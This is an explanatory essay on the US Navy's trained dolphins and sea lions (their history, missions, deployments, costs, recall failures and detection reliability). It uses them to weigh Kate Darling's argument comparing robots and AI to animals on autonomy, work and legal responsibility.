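# The US Navy Marine Mammal Program as an analogy for controlling semi-autonomous military agents

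## The Navy's dolphins and sea lions since 1959

The US Navy Marine Mammal Program trains bottlenose dolphins and California sea lions to find mines, recover equipment from the seabed and detect swimmers and divers near ships and harbors. It is based at Point Loma in San Diego, at a Navy research center now called Naval Information Warfare Center Pacific (NIWC Pacific). The animals work untethered in open water, often out of sight of their handlers, who train them, send them out, read their responses and call them back. People who write about robots and AI weapons have taken an interest in the program because it has given the military decades of experience with capable agents that nobody can steer from moment to moment. How far that experience applies to robots and AI weapons depends a good deal on what the animals look for, how often the Navy has used them in real operations, and how many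 people it takes to keep them working.

### Origins

The program grew out of torpedo design. Navy scientists had heard that dolphins swim with unusual efficiency, and they wanted to know whether the animals reduced drag in a way engineers could copy. Haun's Navy brochure, *U.S. Navy Marine Mammal Program* (1997), traces the start to 1959, when a Navy scientist began working with Notty, a Pacific white-sided dolphin at Marineland of the Pacific, an oceanarium near Los Angeles. The *Annotated Bibliography of Publications from the U.S. Navy's Marine Mammal Program* (1998), from SSC San Diego (now NIWC Pacific), reports that the early work found no special hydrodynamic ability, though the staff suspected that their facilities and instruments had limited the data. By 1998 the Navy had returned to the question with better equipment.

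Sources give three starting dates for the program, mostly because they count from different events. NIWC Pacific's *Marine Mammal Program*, the Navy's current public page, uses 1959, the year of the first experiments at Marineland. SSC San Diego used 1960, when the Navy acquired a white-sided dolphin for drag studies, probably as part of the same line of research. Naval Undersea Museum's *Marine Mammals* uses 1963, when an organized program began at Point Mugu, on the coast northwest of Los Angeles. It describes the aim as finding out whether animals could do jobs that were difficult or dangerous for human divers. The 1963 date is more relevant to the use of animals as working military agents, because the Navy's earlier research was on the dolphin's body shape.

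The most important demonstration came in 1965, when a young bottlenose dolphin named Tuffy took part in Sealab II, an experiment in which divers lived in a habitat 200 feet (about 60 meters) down off La Jolla, California. Tuffy carried tools and messages between the surface and the divers. SSC San Diego considered it a major accomplishment of these years to show that trained dolphins and sea lions could work reliably in the open sea without a tether. *Research with Navy Marine Mammals Benefits Animal Care, Conservation and Biology* (Houser, Finneran and Ridgway, 2010) adds that Tuffy and several other dolphins later helped recover missile cradles, practice mines and practice rockets from the sea floor. According to Haun, Sealab II and a series of missile recoveries in 1966 led the Navy to set up a development program that lasted a little over twenty years and produced the systems it later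 sent to the fleet.

The program began moving from Point Mugu to San Diego in 1967. Some staff and animals went to a new laboratory at Kaneohe Bay in Hawaii, the rest later moved to Point Loma in San Diego, and the Navy closed the Point Mugu site in 1970. The Hawaii laboratory closed in 1993 in a round of base closures, and most of its animals moved to San Diego. Until the early 1990s the Navy kept mine hunting and swimmer defense secret, so it could not answer rumors of armed dolphins.

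### Why these two species

The Navy tested more than 20 species of dolphins, whales, sea lions, seals, sharks and marine birds, according to the Naval Undersea Museum, and NIWC Pacific adds rays and sea turtles to the list. Some species it later rejected could dive deep. In a project called Deep Ops, a pilot whale attached a recovery device to a dummy torpedo at 1,654 feet (504 meters), and the Navy found that belugas could dive to at least 2,100 feet (640 meters). The Navy dropped belugas because of the operational limits of using an Arctic animal, according to Lauterborn (2025), in *How Dolphins and Sea Lions Became Secret Weapons of the Cold War*. Houser and colleagues write that the Navy chose bottlenose dolphins and California sea lions because they were robust and adapted to many different tasks. Both can also dive repeatedly without decompression sickness, the illness that limits human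 divers.

The dolphin contributes echolocation, a biological sonar. It sends out clicks, which its fatty forehead focuses into a beam, and listens for the echoes, which reach its inner ear through the lower jaw. Jim Finneran, a scientist with the program, told Military Times in 2024 that the dolphin gets an object's distance from the delay between click and echo, and that finer details of the echo carry information about the object's shape and material.

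In an experiment that SSC San Diego lists under 1980, W. W. L. Au and K. J. Snyder tested how far away a dolphin could detect a water-filled steel sphere in open water. The sphere was 7.62 centimeters across, slightly larger than a tennis ball, and the dolphin detected it half the time at 113 meters. MIT Technology Review's *A brief history of the US Navy's dolphins* (2019) gives a longer distance, 584 feet (178 meters), for a ball of about the same size, but does not name an experiment.

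The size of a reward can also affect how readily a dolphin reports a target. In 1984 Au and C. W. Turl had a dolphin search for targets in front of a screen of cork spheres, which produced confusing echoes, and varied the number of fish it earned for right answers. With more fish at stake, the dolphin reported more real targets but also raised more false alarms, while its ability to distinguish targets from the confusing echoes stayed roughly constant.

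Sea lions have sensitive directional hearing under water, which lets them home in on the source of a sound, and they see well in dim light. The U.S. Navy's *NMMP FAQ*, a page from 2004, says they can also maneuver in tight spaces and go ashore if the job requires it.

### Missions and numbered systems

The two species' different senses largely determine their jobs. The Naval Undersea Museum's *Marine Mammals Missions* divides the work into three missions. Dolphins hunt for mines, which emit no signal and so require sonar to find. Sea lions recover practice mines and test equipment fitted with pingers, small devices that emit a tone. Both species guard harbors and ships against intruders.

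In all three, the animal's task normally ends when it marks what it has found with a buoy or a line so that people can deal with it. According to the museum, working near live mines is less hazardous to the animals than it sounds, because the mines respond to the magnetic disturbance of a steel ship, which a dolphin doesn't produce.

The Navy treats its animals as part of larger "marine mammal systems". It explained in 2004 that a system includes the personnel, equipment, procedures, logistics and documentation used together to do one job. In 1997 each system had four to eight animals, an officer in charge and several enlisted sailors. By 2004 there were five systems, numbered Mk 4 to Mk 8. ("Mk" is short for "mark", the military word for a type within a category, and doesn't refer to marking mines.) Haun described the first four systems, and Defense Industry Daily's *Flipper Can Find It*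 covers all five.

| System | Animals | What they find | What they leave behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mk 4 | Dolphins | Mines moored above the seabed | A marker near the mine |
| Mk 5 | Sea lions | Practice mines and test equipment with pingers | A recovery line fastened to the object |
| Mk 6 | Dolphins and sea lions | Swimmers, divers and the small craft that carry them | A marker at or on the intruder |
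| Mk 7 | Dolphins | Mines lying on the seabed or buried in it | A marker near the mine |
| Mk 8 | Dolphins | Mines in shallow water, so that the first troops ashore have a safe corridor | A marker near the mine |

The Navy's Mk 5 sea lion system entered service in 1975, and its animals can work at depths of up to 1,000 feet (305 meters). The main argument for it is economic. According to the Navy, one sea lion, two handlers and a rubber boat can replace a full-sized vessel and its crew, a group of divers and their medical support staff.

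The case for the mine-hunting systems has been stronger, because for a long time nothing else could do part of their work. In *Mine-hunting dolphins of the Navy*, Moore (1997) reported that the mine warfare plan for 1994–1995 identified marine mammals as the Navy's only means of countering buried mines. Drones now do the easier searches, in shallow water free of rock, kelp and other obstacles.

### Deployments

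The Navy's standard is to have animals at work anywhere in the world within 72 hours of a request. It has seldom needed to meet that standard, and Hsu remarked on how few deployments there had been in a 2007 radio report, *Anti-Terror Dolphins, Sea Lions Train in San Diego*.

The Navy first deployed its dolphins in 1970–71, when they guarded an Army ammunition pier in Cam Ranh Bay, Vietnam, against underwater saboteurs. There were five of them, according to the 2003 Smithsonian magazine article *Uncle Sam's Dolphins*.

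The second deployment came during the Iran–Iraq War, when dolphins patrolled the waters around the command ship USS La Salle off Bahrain. The Navy dates this to 1987–88, and the Naval Undersea Museum to 1986–87. Smithsonian magazine again reports five dolphins, while *How dolphins protect the US nuclear arsenal* (Sukin, 2022) reports six and says they escorted Kuwaiti oil tankers.

In peacetime, Navy dolphins helped secure the San Diego waterfront during the 1996 Republican convention. After the attacks of September 2001, they patrolled outside military installations and other possible targets in the United States. When the Iraq war began in 2003, the Navy sent animals to the Persian Gulf to guard against hostile swimmers and hunt for mines. Sea lions there trained to attach restraint devices to intruders.

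The most often cited operation took place at the Iraqi port of Umm Qasr in March 2003. REMUS underwater drones first surveyed the bottom with sonar, on runs of up to 20 hours, and picked out more than 200 suspicious objects. The drones could not tell a mine from a natural feature, so nine dolphins went out with their handlers to inspect the objects and mark the mines. Divers then dealt with whatever the dolphins had marked.

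Accounts of the result differ widely. Smithsonian magazine credited the whole force, which included Navy SEALs and Marine reconnaissance swimmers, with helping to disarm more than 100 mines and booby traps. *Men, Mammals, and Machines*, a July 2003 press release from the Office of Naval Research, reports that the teams of drones, dolphins and divers tagged and destroyed "several mines". The larger number may include booby traps and objects that divers found on their own. Neither account gives a figure for the dolphins alone, so "more than 100" can't be treated as their total.

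The fighting at Umm Qasr was largely over when the dolphins cleared mines there, although the war was still going on and Smithsonian magazine described this as the first time marine mammals had cleared mines in an active combat situation. Today I Found Out's *The U.S. Navy's Remarkable Marine Mammal Program* recounts that coalition troops captured the port on March 21 and then had to clear the mines before they could land supplies. Ships could enter about a week after the war began, and the first brought food. The dolphins were doing a real military task, but in a much calmer setting than most people imagine when they hear of animals in combat. The mines stayed where Iraqi forces had left them, and friendly troops already held the harbor.

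Since then, the animals' steadiest work has been guard duty. Trident missile submarines, which carry part of the US nuclear arsenal, are based at Kings Bay in Georgia and Bangor in Washington State. In 2007, marine mammals were serving at the Georgia base, and the Navy was studying whether to send them to Washington. By 2022, Sukin reported, they were at both. In the Department of War's May 2024 article *Marine Mammal Program Contributes to National Security*, Drew Walter, a senior Defense Department official for nuclear matters, called protecting these submarines a particularly important mission.

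The National Marine Mammal Foundation, which provides training and veterinary care for the Navy's animals, states in *The U.S. Navy Marine Mammal Program* that they have been operational almost continuously since the September 2001 attacks. The standing duty described above explains why this statement and Hsu's are both correct. The animals have a long record of routine training, recovery and patrol, but only a short record of work in war zones, where they mostly watched for swimmers.

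### Size, cost and organization

In 2023, the year of the latest detailed count, the program had 77 dolphins, 47 sea lions and a budget of $40 million. About $21 million of that went to food, medicine, veterinary care, husbandry and facilities, according to SOFX, a military news site. Military Times gave a round figure of 120 animals in April 2024. The herd has not grown much since 2003, when it had 75 dolphins and 25 sea lions, but the cost has. Smithsonian magazine reported spending of up to $14 million a year in 2003, and Sukin reported a budget of just over $8 million in the 1980s. These figures are not adjusted for inflation.

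NIWC Pacific's Reconnaissance and Interdiction Division manages the program. In 2004 the operational systems belonged to the fleet's explosive ordnance disposal units, the Navy's bomb-disposal specialists, while the San Diego center supplied them with animals, hardware and training. Civilians do much of the daily work. Navy Times' *Sea lions, dolphins still fleet's underwater guardians* (2015) described the trainers and handlers as led by civilians and contractors. *Should Dolphins Go to War for Us?*, an article Freitas wrote for a group that campaigns to end the program, listed 54 Navy civilians, 6 Army veterinarians, 220 contractors and 22 students under the 2023 budget.

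A year later, Military Times gave a lower figure of roughly 200 personnel, with nearly 20 veterinarians on call, and noted that every dolphin has a primary and a secondary handler. By Freitas's numbers, the Navy employs between two and three people per animal and spends about $320,000 per animal each year. In a December 2022 law reprinted by CustomsMobile, Congress barred the Navy from spending money to wind down the Mk 6 port-security and Mk 7 mine-search systems without a formal waiver.

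## What the animal decides and what its handlers decide

Calling the Navy's dolphins and sea lions autonomous can mean that they swim untethered, that they judge whether an object is a target, or that they decide whether to use force against it. The animals do swim untethered, and their handlers rely on them to recognize targets, but the Navy says that people decide whether to use force. Saying that a dolphin hunts mines on its own can suggest that it has all three kinds of autonomy, so it helps to trace who makes each decision during a mission.

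### A mine search

People choose the search area. According to the Naval Undersea Museum, two or three handlers typically take one animal there in a small boat, and it dives at a handler's command. The animal chooses its path, aims its sonar, and judges on its own whether an echo comes from a mine. When it returns, it taps a front paddle on the side of the boat if it has found something and a back paddle if it hasn't. The handlers get no indication of how sure the animal is.

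The handler decides what to do after a dolphin finds something. At Umm Qasr, where drones had already picked out the objects to check, the handler usually sent the dolphin back down with a transponder, Smithsonian magazine reported. Divers later followed the transponder's pings to the mine.

Mike Rothe, the program's director in 2015, told Navy Times that the Navy trains dolphins to disable mines as well as mark them, but that they have never worked on live explosives.

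### A swimmer search

A search for swimmers begins the same way but ends with the animal touching a person. HeraldNet's *Navy's use of dolphins opposed* reports that the animal alerts a patrol boat, takes a floating marker from the crew, places it above the swimmer and finally attaches a ring to the swimmer's leg. Rothe said that a sea lion returns to the boat after finding a swimmer, takes a cuff with a line attached and pushes it onto the swimmer's thigh. A security boat then reels the swimmer in. The Los Angeles Times (2007) reported that both species learn to do this. Because the animal has to come back for the equipment, people can stop the process, for example by keeping the cuff when they know that a Navy diver is in the water.

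The animal makes only a narrow judgment. At Kings Bay, the sea lions have to distinguish human swimmers from wildlife, but not friendly swimmers from hostile ones. In its 2004 answers to common questions, the U.S. Navy said that dolphins can't tell enemy divers or vessels from friendly ones, so it would be unwise to give "that kind of decision authority to an animal". The animals learn to mark every mine or every swimmer in an area, and the decision about which are hostile "is always left to humans".

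In practice the distinction is a little less clear. The Navy also wrote that its animals leave the area before security forces apprehend a swimmer, but a sea lion that clamps a cuff on a swimmer's thigh has already done part of the apprehending. Clamping the cuff is a mild use of force, and the handler authorizes it by giving the sea lion the cuff. Contact can also be rough. A former Navy SEAL told MeatEater's *Bar Room Banter* that dolphins marking divers in exercises hit them like "a ton of bricks", and according to MyBaseGuide's *Navy Marine Mammal Program*, trainers who dive with these dolphins wear helmets and chest plates.

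MyBaseGuide also recounts a story from Commander Robert Seligman, who first swam against the Navy's swimmer-detection dolphins in 1990. In it, someone cut open a pen in San Diego Bay to free a dolphin, which promptly found the intruder and kept hitting him because nobody rewarded it with fish. The story is undated and may be exaggerated. If it is true, the dolphin used force that nobody had ordered, because it was following its training and no handler was there to end the exercise.

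### Allegations of armed dolphins

Former trainers and anonymous sources have claimed that the Navy went much further than training animals to attach cuffs. In the late 1980s the Seattle Post-Intelligencer quoted anonymous sources who said the Navy trained animals to attack and kill divers. A Navy spokesman replied, "We have never trained dolphins to kill," according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Militarization of Our Friend Flipper*.

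The most specific allegation came from Rick Trout, a civilian who trained dolphins and sea lions under a Navy contract from 1985 to 1988. In The Seattle Times' *Killer Dolphins?* (1990), Trout described a fiberglass nose cone holding a .45-caliber bullet, which would fire when the dolphin rammed a diver. Trout said the animals practiced without bullets and not very successfully, and that one dolphin repeatedly failed to strike its target and "just laid its chin on the guy's shoulder". An unnamed Pentagon official denied that the gun existed or that anyone planned to build it. The Navy's spokesman declined to comment because details of the program were classified.

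Trout had worked inside the program, and another former trainer, David Reams, agreed that nose cones had fallen off dolphins during training. An animal-rights activist had also filmed a dolphin swimming with one. But a nose cone needn't hold a gun. *Project Deep Ops* (Bowers and Henderson, 1972), a Navy report on recovering objects with whales, includes a picture of a dolphin nose cup with a tip that came off when the animal pressed it against something. Film of a dolphin wearing a cone therefore can't show whether the cone held a gun, and the claim about bullets rests on testimony. The Navy has since denied it, writing in 2004 that it had never trained its animals to injure people or to carry weapons to destroy ships.

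The subject came up again at a Pentagon briefing on May 5, 2026, after the Wall Street Journal reported that Iranian officials had talked of using mine-carrying dolphins against US warships. When a reporter asked about this, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth said, "I can't confirm or deny whether we have kamikaze dolphins," and added that Iran had none, according to Fox News.

Hegseth was smiling when he made the remark, and it isn't evidence of anything. A Navy spokesman later told The Daily Wire that the program focuses on defensive missions, but would not discuss specific capabilities (*Are 'Kamikaze Dolphins' Real?*).

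### Control without a tether

Handlers have little real-time control over military dolphins once they are in the water. Fox News wrote that they have none, but handlers can play underwater tones that the animals associate with commands, according to the Naval Undersea Museum. A tone only works for behavior the animal has already learned, so most of the control has to come from training.

The Navy's training builds on the animals' natural behavior. "The animals are natural hunters, we just change what they're hunting for," the program's director told Military Times in *Inside the Navy's Marine Mammal Program* (2024). "You can't force them to do anything they don't want to do," Dee Jennings, who trained dolphins for the Iraq deployment, told the Associated Press in *The dolphin platoon is Navy's most effective mine-finding team* (Tran, 2003). Jennings used food, rubs and verbal encouragement,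 and said training takes eight to ten years.

Bowers and Henderson described in detail how trainers built this kind of control in Deep Ops, which ran from 1969 to 1971 with two killer whales, Ahab and Ishmael, and two pilot whales, Morgan and Pip. Trainers rewarded small steps toward each behavior, then joined the behaviors into a chain: take a grabbing device, dive to the target, attach the device, and bring back the mouthpiece. Once a whale was good at the chain, trainers generally gave it fish only for completing the whole chain.

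To teach recall, the trainers rewarded a whale for swimming to a buzzer and bumping it. Morgan needed 28 training days before he would swim to it from anywhere in his pen. The whales then rehearsed in a larger enclosure, in the bay and finally in the open ocean. When they first practiced following a boat, they got a reward every 30 seconds, but at sea they had to wait 3 to 20 minutes. Their skills often slipped when bad weather kept the crew from holding five ocean sessions a week.

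The trainers also had to know each animal. Ahab preferred bonito to mackerel, so they used mackerel as his routine reward and a whole bonito as a better one. Ishmael's treat was mackerel. Trainers learned to "read" each whale from its appetite, attentiveness and speed in following the boat. Bowers and Henderson reported that these subjective judgments usually predicted how the whale would perform.

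Besides giving rewards, the trainers used mild electric shocks to stop Morgan from rubbing against boat hulls and buoys, and on rare occasions they withheld food for a day from an animal with very low motivation. MyBaseGuide reports that the program now never withholds food as a training method. Rewards could reinforce the wrong behavior. Ahab knew that he earned fish when the floats came off his grabber, so he sometimes approached the target from a bad angle and kept banging until the device broke or shook loose.

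### When recall fails

Deep Ops lost Ishmael on February 19, 1971. After one good dive to 500 feet (about 150 meters), he made two shallow ones and spat out the device on the second. He slapped the water with his tail and fins, as he often had when trainers pressed him, and swam off a few hundred yards. When the trainers lowered the recall buzzer, he turned back toward the boat, but after a couple of minutes he swam away again. His radio transmitter was working only intermittently, and the crew lost contact. They searched for several days with boats and helicopters but did not find him.

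The National Archives' *Playing Fetch with Pilot Whales* (2015) describes Ishmael's departure as an escape. The project staff blamed the tracking gear and were convinced they could have approached him and regained control if they had known where he was.

They had some support for this view four months later, when Ahab left the boat on the way home. For more than 14 hours he answered the recall and followed the boat only when the crew happened to be going his way. The tracking gear worked this time, and after 24 hours and more than 50 nautical miles (93 kilometers) they led him back to his pen. The recall signal had failed with both whales, but the crew recovered Ahab because they could follow him until he was willing to cooperate.

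Killer whales in an experimental project are a poor guide to how often the Navy's current animals stray. SOFREP's *The US Navy's MK 6 Attack Dolphins* reports that the program releases its animals almost daily and that only a few have ever failed to return. This is plausible, but SOFREP gives no count.

The best-known case from a war zone is Tacoma, a dolphin who went missing at Umm Qasr in 2003. CBS News' *Mine-Hunting Dolphin AWOL In Iraq?*, citing the London Times, reported that nobody had seen him since he left on his first mission, and that calling his name and offering his favorite fish hadn't worked. His handler wasn't worried after 24 hours. Jennings later confirmed to the Associated Press that Tacoma had been away for about 48 hours, but considered the reports overblown. He said the dolphins carried tracking devices and often took "day trips", and "They always come home." The handlers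 evidently knew their animals well enough to expect this. Still, a commander who needs a channel cleared by a set date can't rely on a dolphin that may be gone for two days.

### Do the animals choose to come back?

Scott Savitz, an engineer at the research organization RAND who once worked with the Navy's mine warfare command, told CNN that the animals could leave whenever they go into open water. He said they come back for the free fish, the game of finding things and the protection from predators, and so "actively choose to stay in the program" (carried by CP24 as *Are military dolphins working in the Strait of Hormuz?*).

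Ric O'Barry, an activist who worked with the dolphins on the television series *Flipper*, thinks Navy dolphins return because of food. He writes in *Use of Dolphins by the U.S. Navy* that at sea they wear a Velcro strip around the snout, which keeps them from opening their mouths to catch fish, and that handlers remove it when they return. If that is so, the dolphins can't feed themselves while they are away, and their return is hardly a free choice. O'Barry adds that dolphins stop responding once they are full, which is why *Flipper* needed five of them.

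Some of the program's experience also counts against Savitz. According to MyBaseGuide, wild pods usually shut out a Navy dolphin that tries to join them, so the wild may not be much of an alternative. When the Navy first released Ishmael into a lagoon in 1969, he immediately tried to get back into his pen, and Bowers and Henderson noted that trained dolphins and small whales tend to retreat to familiar territory. An animal may come back because it prefers the life, because it is hungry, or because the pen is the only place it knows. Its return alone doesn't establish which, much less that it accepts the military purpose. After Tacoma's disappearance, PETA (2003) argued that dolphins don't understand that purpose.

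Critics also object to the animals' treatment and deaths. A dolphin named Nalu died of heart failure in 1988, 11 days after the Navy moved it from Hawaii to the cold water of Hood Canal in Washington State, and animal-rights groups sued. Trout accused handlers of kicking and hitting animals. The Navy wrote in 2004 that the federal Marine Mammal Commission had found the abuse charges false and the animals' care "exemplary". However, The Seattle Times reported that the commission confirmed isolated instances of abuse in a February 1989 follow-up, though it found no widespread problem.

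The Earth Island Institute, an environmental group, blames the Iraq deployment for the later illness of Makai, who served alongside Tacoma. This complaint is weaker because Makai was 46, and Jennings put the usual lifespan in captivity at about 40.

### How reliable the animals' reports are

Two people who have worked with the dolphins have made strong claims about their accuracy without offering data. Jennings said in 2003 that "Detection is 100 percent," and Seligman told MyBaseGuide that when a dolphin reports a mine, you can be confident it is one. When Jennings spoke, the team had found no mines in the port of Umm Qasr itself, which could mean that there were none or that the dolphins had missed some.

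*Dolphins Can Maintain Vigilant Behavior through Echolocation for 15 Days* (Branstetter, Finneran and colleagues, 2012) has the best measurements of dolphins' attention over long periods. The researchers put one dolphin at a time in a floating pen about 6 meters square in San Diego Bay, with eight listening stations around the edge. After 2 to 30 minutes, a simulated target appeared at a random station and stayed for two minutes. When the dolphin clicked at that station, electronics played back an echo that imitated a target 98 to 302 meters away. The dolphin got fish if it pressed a paddle while the target was present. Pressing the paddle at any other time earned nothing and delayed the next target by two minutes.

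Two dolphins, a female called SAY and a male called NAY, each did this around the clock for three sessions of five days.

| | SAY, sessions 1 to 3 | NAY, sessions 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Targets detected | 96.3%, 98.6%, 99.6% | 75.3%, 77.9%, 86.2% |
| Targets missed | 15, 6, 2 | 104, 95, 60 |
| False alarms | 7, 0, 5 | 15, 13, 11 |

Both made more errors as a session wore on, but this effect shrank with practice. The researchers then planned a 30-day session for SAY, the better of the two, but a winter storm ended it on day 15. By then SAY had faced about 78 targets a day with near-perfect results and no significant decline. By comparison, *The vigilance decrement*, a review of research on sustained attention, quotes the book *Canine Ergonomics*, which mentions a paper in which explosive-detection dogs needed a rest after 45 to 60 minutes.

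The experiment is good evidence that a dolphin can stay attentive for days, but it doesn't give a success rate for finding mines. The dolphins searched eight known spots from a small pen, with frequent targets and a fish for every hit. They didn't have to tell a mine from a rock or search an unfamiliar harbor where they might find nothing all day. According to *Cetacean Acoustic Welfare in Wild and Managed-Care Settings*, pile-driver noise significantly reduced Navy dolphins' detection of targets in an echolocation task. The 15-day result comes from one dolphin, chosen because it was good at the job, while another, NAY, missed about a fifth of its targets.

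Such errors make the division of labor important, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a harbor holds 210 suspicious objects, including 10 mines. A dolphin reports 90% of the mines and mistakes 5% of the other 200 objects for mines. It will correctly report 9 mines, miss 1 and raise 10 false alarms. Only 9 of its 19 reports, or 47%, are correct, even though it is right about most objects, because harmless objects outnumber mines by 20 to 1.

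If divers inspect all 19 objects, they will find the 10 false alarms and lose only time on them. But they won't find the missed mine, because it is among the 191 objects the dolphin passed over, and nobody has told them to look there. A second dolphin might find it, unless the mine is hard to detect for a reason that would affect both animals. The second search would also add about 10 false alarms.

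If every report triggered an attack with no one checking, more than half of the attacks would hit harmless objects, and the missed mine would still be there. Attacks on rocks and old anchors would mostly waste explosives, but attacks on swimmers could kill fishermen. Even a perfectly accurate dolphin wouldn't solve this problem, because the swimmer it correctly found might be one of the Navy's own divers.

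## Kate Darling's argument about robots, work and responsibility

Kate Darling, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studies how people interact with robots. In *The New Breed* (Darling, 2022), first published in 2021, she argues that we should compare robots with animals rather than people. Mine-hunting dolphins are one of her examples.

Her Wired essay, *Robots are animals, not humans* (Darling, 2021), discusses military dolphins at greater length. It opens with Boris Zhurid, a trainer who sold 27 animals from the former Soviet program to Iran. Darling quotes an old brochure from a sonar manufacturer that describes a dolphin as a self-propelled vehicle with built-in sonar and an on-board computer. Her point is that the description would fit an underwater drone just as well.

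Darling argues that robots, like animals, have a different kind of intelligence from ours, that such agents can supplement people instead of replacing them, and that people remain responsible for what the agents do. A reader can accept any one of these premises without the others, and the example of the Navy's dolphins supports some of them much better than others.

### Premise 1: robots, like animals, have a different kind of intelligence

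Darling writes that animals, like robots, "can sense, make their own decisions, act on the world, and learn", and that both perceive the world differently from us. Some roboticists define a robot similarly, as a machine that senses, thinks and acts. She admits that this definition has unclear boundaries, since a smartphone arguably meets it but many roboticists wouldn't call one a robot. Her book is mainly about machines with bodies, but she thinks much of the argument applies to AI in general.

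Her best evidence is the kind of mistake that machines make. In the Wired essay she describes a University of Tübingen study of software that identified fish in photographs. The researchers found that the software relied on human fingers, an error nobody who knew fish would make, because most of its training photos showed people holding up their catch. With dolphins, as with machines, skill at one task is a poor guide to skill at another. Dolphins can detect a small steel ball from more than 100 meters away, but the Navy says they can't tell an enemy diver from a friendly one.

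Darling wrote in 2021 that machines were nowhere near human intelligence or skill, and she quoted the computer scientist Mark Lee, who thought general-purpose AI had made no progress worth mentioning in 60 years. She allowed for an unforeseen breakthrough but thought progress was far more likely to come in many small steps.

AI in 2026 supports her premise but not her forecast. General-purpose models have proved major theorems yet still fail some visual questions that people find easy, a combination of strengths and weaknesses that no human mathematician has.

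Darling was right that machine intelligence differs from human intelligence, but she was wrong to expect it to stay narrow. The evidence that it has broadened comes mostly from AI models without bodies, and a drone that surveys a harbor may still be about as narrow as she expected.

The failed forecast matters because an animal is easier to manage when its abilities are narrow. The Navy does not have to worry that a dolphin will start judging which swimmers are hostile. A developer can use a software update to expand what an AI system does, so people have to set and enforce the kind of limits that a dolphin has by nature.

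### Premise 2: such agents supplement people and need not replace them

Darling illustrates this premise with the honeyguide, an African bird that leads Yao villagers to beehives. The villagers open the hive and take the honey, and the bird eats the exposed comb and grubs. She thinks technology "can and should be a supplement to our own abilities". She objects to the belief that robots will inevitably take over human jobs, because it hides the choices that employers and governments make.

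Darling's industrial examples show people moving to different work. Driverless trucks carry iron ore for the mining company Rio Tinto in Western Australia, but a team in Perth, nearly 1,000 miles (1,600 kilometers) away, coordinates and monitors them. When banks introduced cash machines, each branch needed fewer tellers, but banks opened so many branches that they hired more tellers overall. She also accepts that replacing people with robots is sometimes good. Qatar outlawed human camel jockeys in the mid-2000s and brought in remote-controlled robots, which greatly reduced the use of trafficked children as riders.

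In 2012 the Navy announced that it would wind down part of its marine mammal program and phase in robots by 2017. Darling wrote in 2021 that more than $90 million in investment had not produced a replacement, and she quoted the program's website: "for now, technology is no match for the animals."

The delay is good evidence that drones were harder to build than the Navy expected. It is weaker evidence for Darling's premise, because her premise is about people and the Navy planned to replace animals with machines. Umm Qasr is a better example, because drones, dolphins and divers each did part of the mine clearance there.

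The sea lions that recover practice mines are a counterexample to Darling's argument. The Navy values them mainly because they save it the cost of a ship's crew and a group of divers. Darling could reply that robots automate tasks rather than whole jobs, so the divers will have other work to do. But a navy that needs fewer divers for recovery may employ fewer of them.

A 2022 law protects the port-security and mine-search systems, so the dolphins' continued service after 2021 doesn't show that drones can't do their job.

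In 2026, divers and underwater drones cleared the Strait of Hormuz, reportedly without dolphins. If so, a major mine clearance can now be done without them. This doesn't show that drones find buried mines as well as dolphins do, since there may have been other reasons not to use dolphins, such as the danger to handlers in small boats. Human divers still took part, which fits Darling's premise.

The Navy's experience supports the modest claim that such agents need not replace people. It also supports Darling's point about choice, since Navy planners decided in 2012 to phase out some of the animals and Congress later stepped in to keep them. But it is a poor guide to what broader AI will do. Oxen and dolphins continued to supplement human workers rather than replace them, largely because they could never learn the rest of the job, and employers can't assume AI will have the same limit.

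### Premise 3: people stay responsible for the agents they use

Lawmakers dealt with unpredictable agents long before robots existed. In Science Friday's *Why Oxen Were The Original Robots* (2021), Darling described an ox that gets loose and gores a passer-by when its owner had no reason to expect it. She said "we've always found ways to assign responsibility to the humans".

The ancient laws don't quite support this. Under the Code of Hammurabi, a Babylonian collection of laws from about 1750 BCE, the owner of an ox that killed someone in the street had to pay the victim's family only if the authorities had told him that the ox tended to gore and he had failed to blunt its horns or control it.

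Exodus 21 has a similar structure. The community stoned an ox that killed someone but did not otherwise punish its owner unless people had warned him about the ox and he hadn't confined it. In that case, he could face death or have to pay a ransom. An American Bar Association committee, which Hensler (2020) quotes, saw the rules in this part of Exodus as early tort law, the law on when one person must compensate another for harm. Both codes left the victim's family without compensation for a first attack that nobody could foresee, and critics of autonomous machines fear the same outcome.

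English common law kept the distinction between known and unknown danger. Under the scienter rule, the keeper of a domestic animal is liable if he knew that animal was dangerous. The keeper of a wild animal is strictly liable, even if he did nothing wrong. Asaro (2016) explains in *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents* that we expect a tiger to hurt people if it gets loose, so its keeper is liable for any damage it does.

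Under the traditional rules, if a dog with no history of aggression bites a visitor, its owner is liable only if he was careless. If he knows about that bite and the dog bites again, he is liable even if he was careful. A tiger's keeper is liable even for the first bite, no matter how good the cage was.

Darling contrasts these rules with putting animals on trial. She told Wired that courts tried pigs for injuring children and summoned rats and locusts for destroying crops. The animals had defense lawyers, and the courts acquitted some and sentenced others to death. She places the trials in the Middle Ages, but Reyna writes in *Toward a More Robust New Materialist Politics* (2020) that they were routine until the twentieth century.

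She sees the same mistake in proposals to hold robots accountable. According to InsideHook, a European Parliament committee suggested a legal status in 2016 that would have made robots liable instead of their creators, but the idea was not adopted. Darling is right to reject it. Today's robots own nothing and punishment would not deter them, so making them liable would mainly protect the companies that sell them.

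The measures she prefers mostly take effect before anyone gets hurt. Grommé, Odendaal and ten Berge (2023), in a review also titled *The New Breed*, list robotics commissions, licenses for owners or operators, mandatory training and disclosure of risks. These measures place responsibility largely on owners and producers, and would also make a rule like scienter easier to apply to robots. An owner who has received a warning from the manufacturer can't easily claim ignorance, and a license identifies the person who was in charge of the machine.

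### How far the dolphins support the legal argument

The dolphins give this premise little support. Darling's main examples of responsibility are domestic animals (oxen, pigs, horses and dogs). In the Wired essay, she uses the dolphins to discuss work and technology and doesn't mention liability. Her reliance on domestic animals is typical of the wider debate. Philosophical Disquisitions (2019), a philosophy blog, observes that the most common comparisons between robots and animals use pets and other domesticated animals.

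A Navy dolphin doesn't fit the law that Darling relies on. It is trained but not domesticated, so the common law would probably treat it like a tiger and make its keeper strictly liable. But its keeper is the US government, and in *Laird v. Nelms* (1972) the Supreme Court held that the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the government for injuries, doesn't allow strict liability claims. A civilian swimmer hurt by a Navy dolphin would have to show that someone in the Navy was careless. Strict liability, the rule that would protect victims best, therefore doesn't cover the animals that most resemble military robots.

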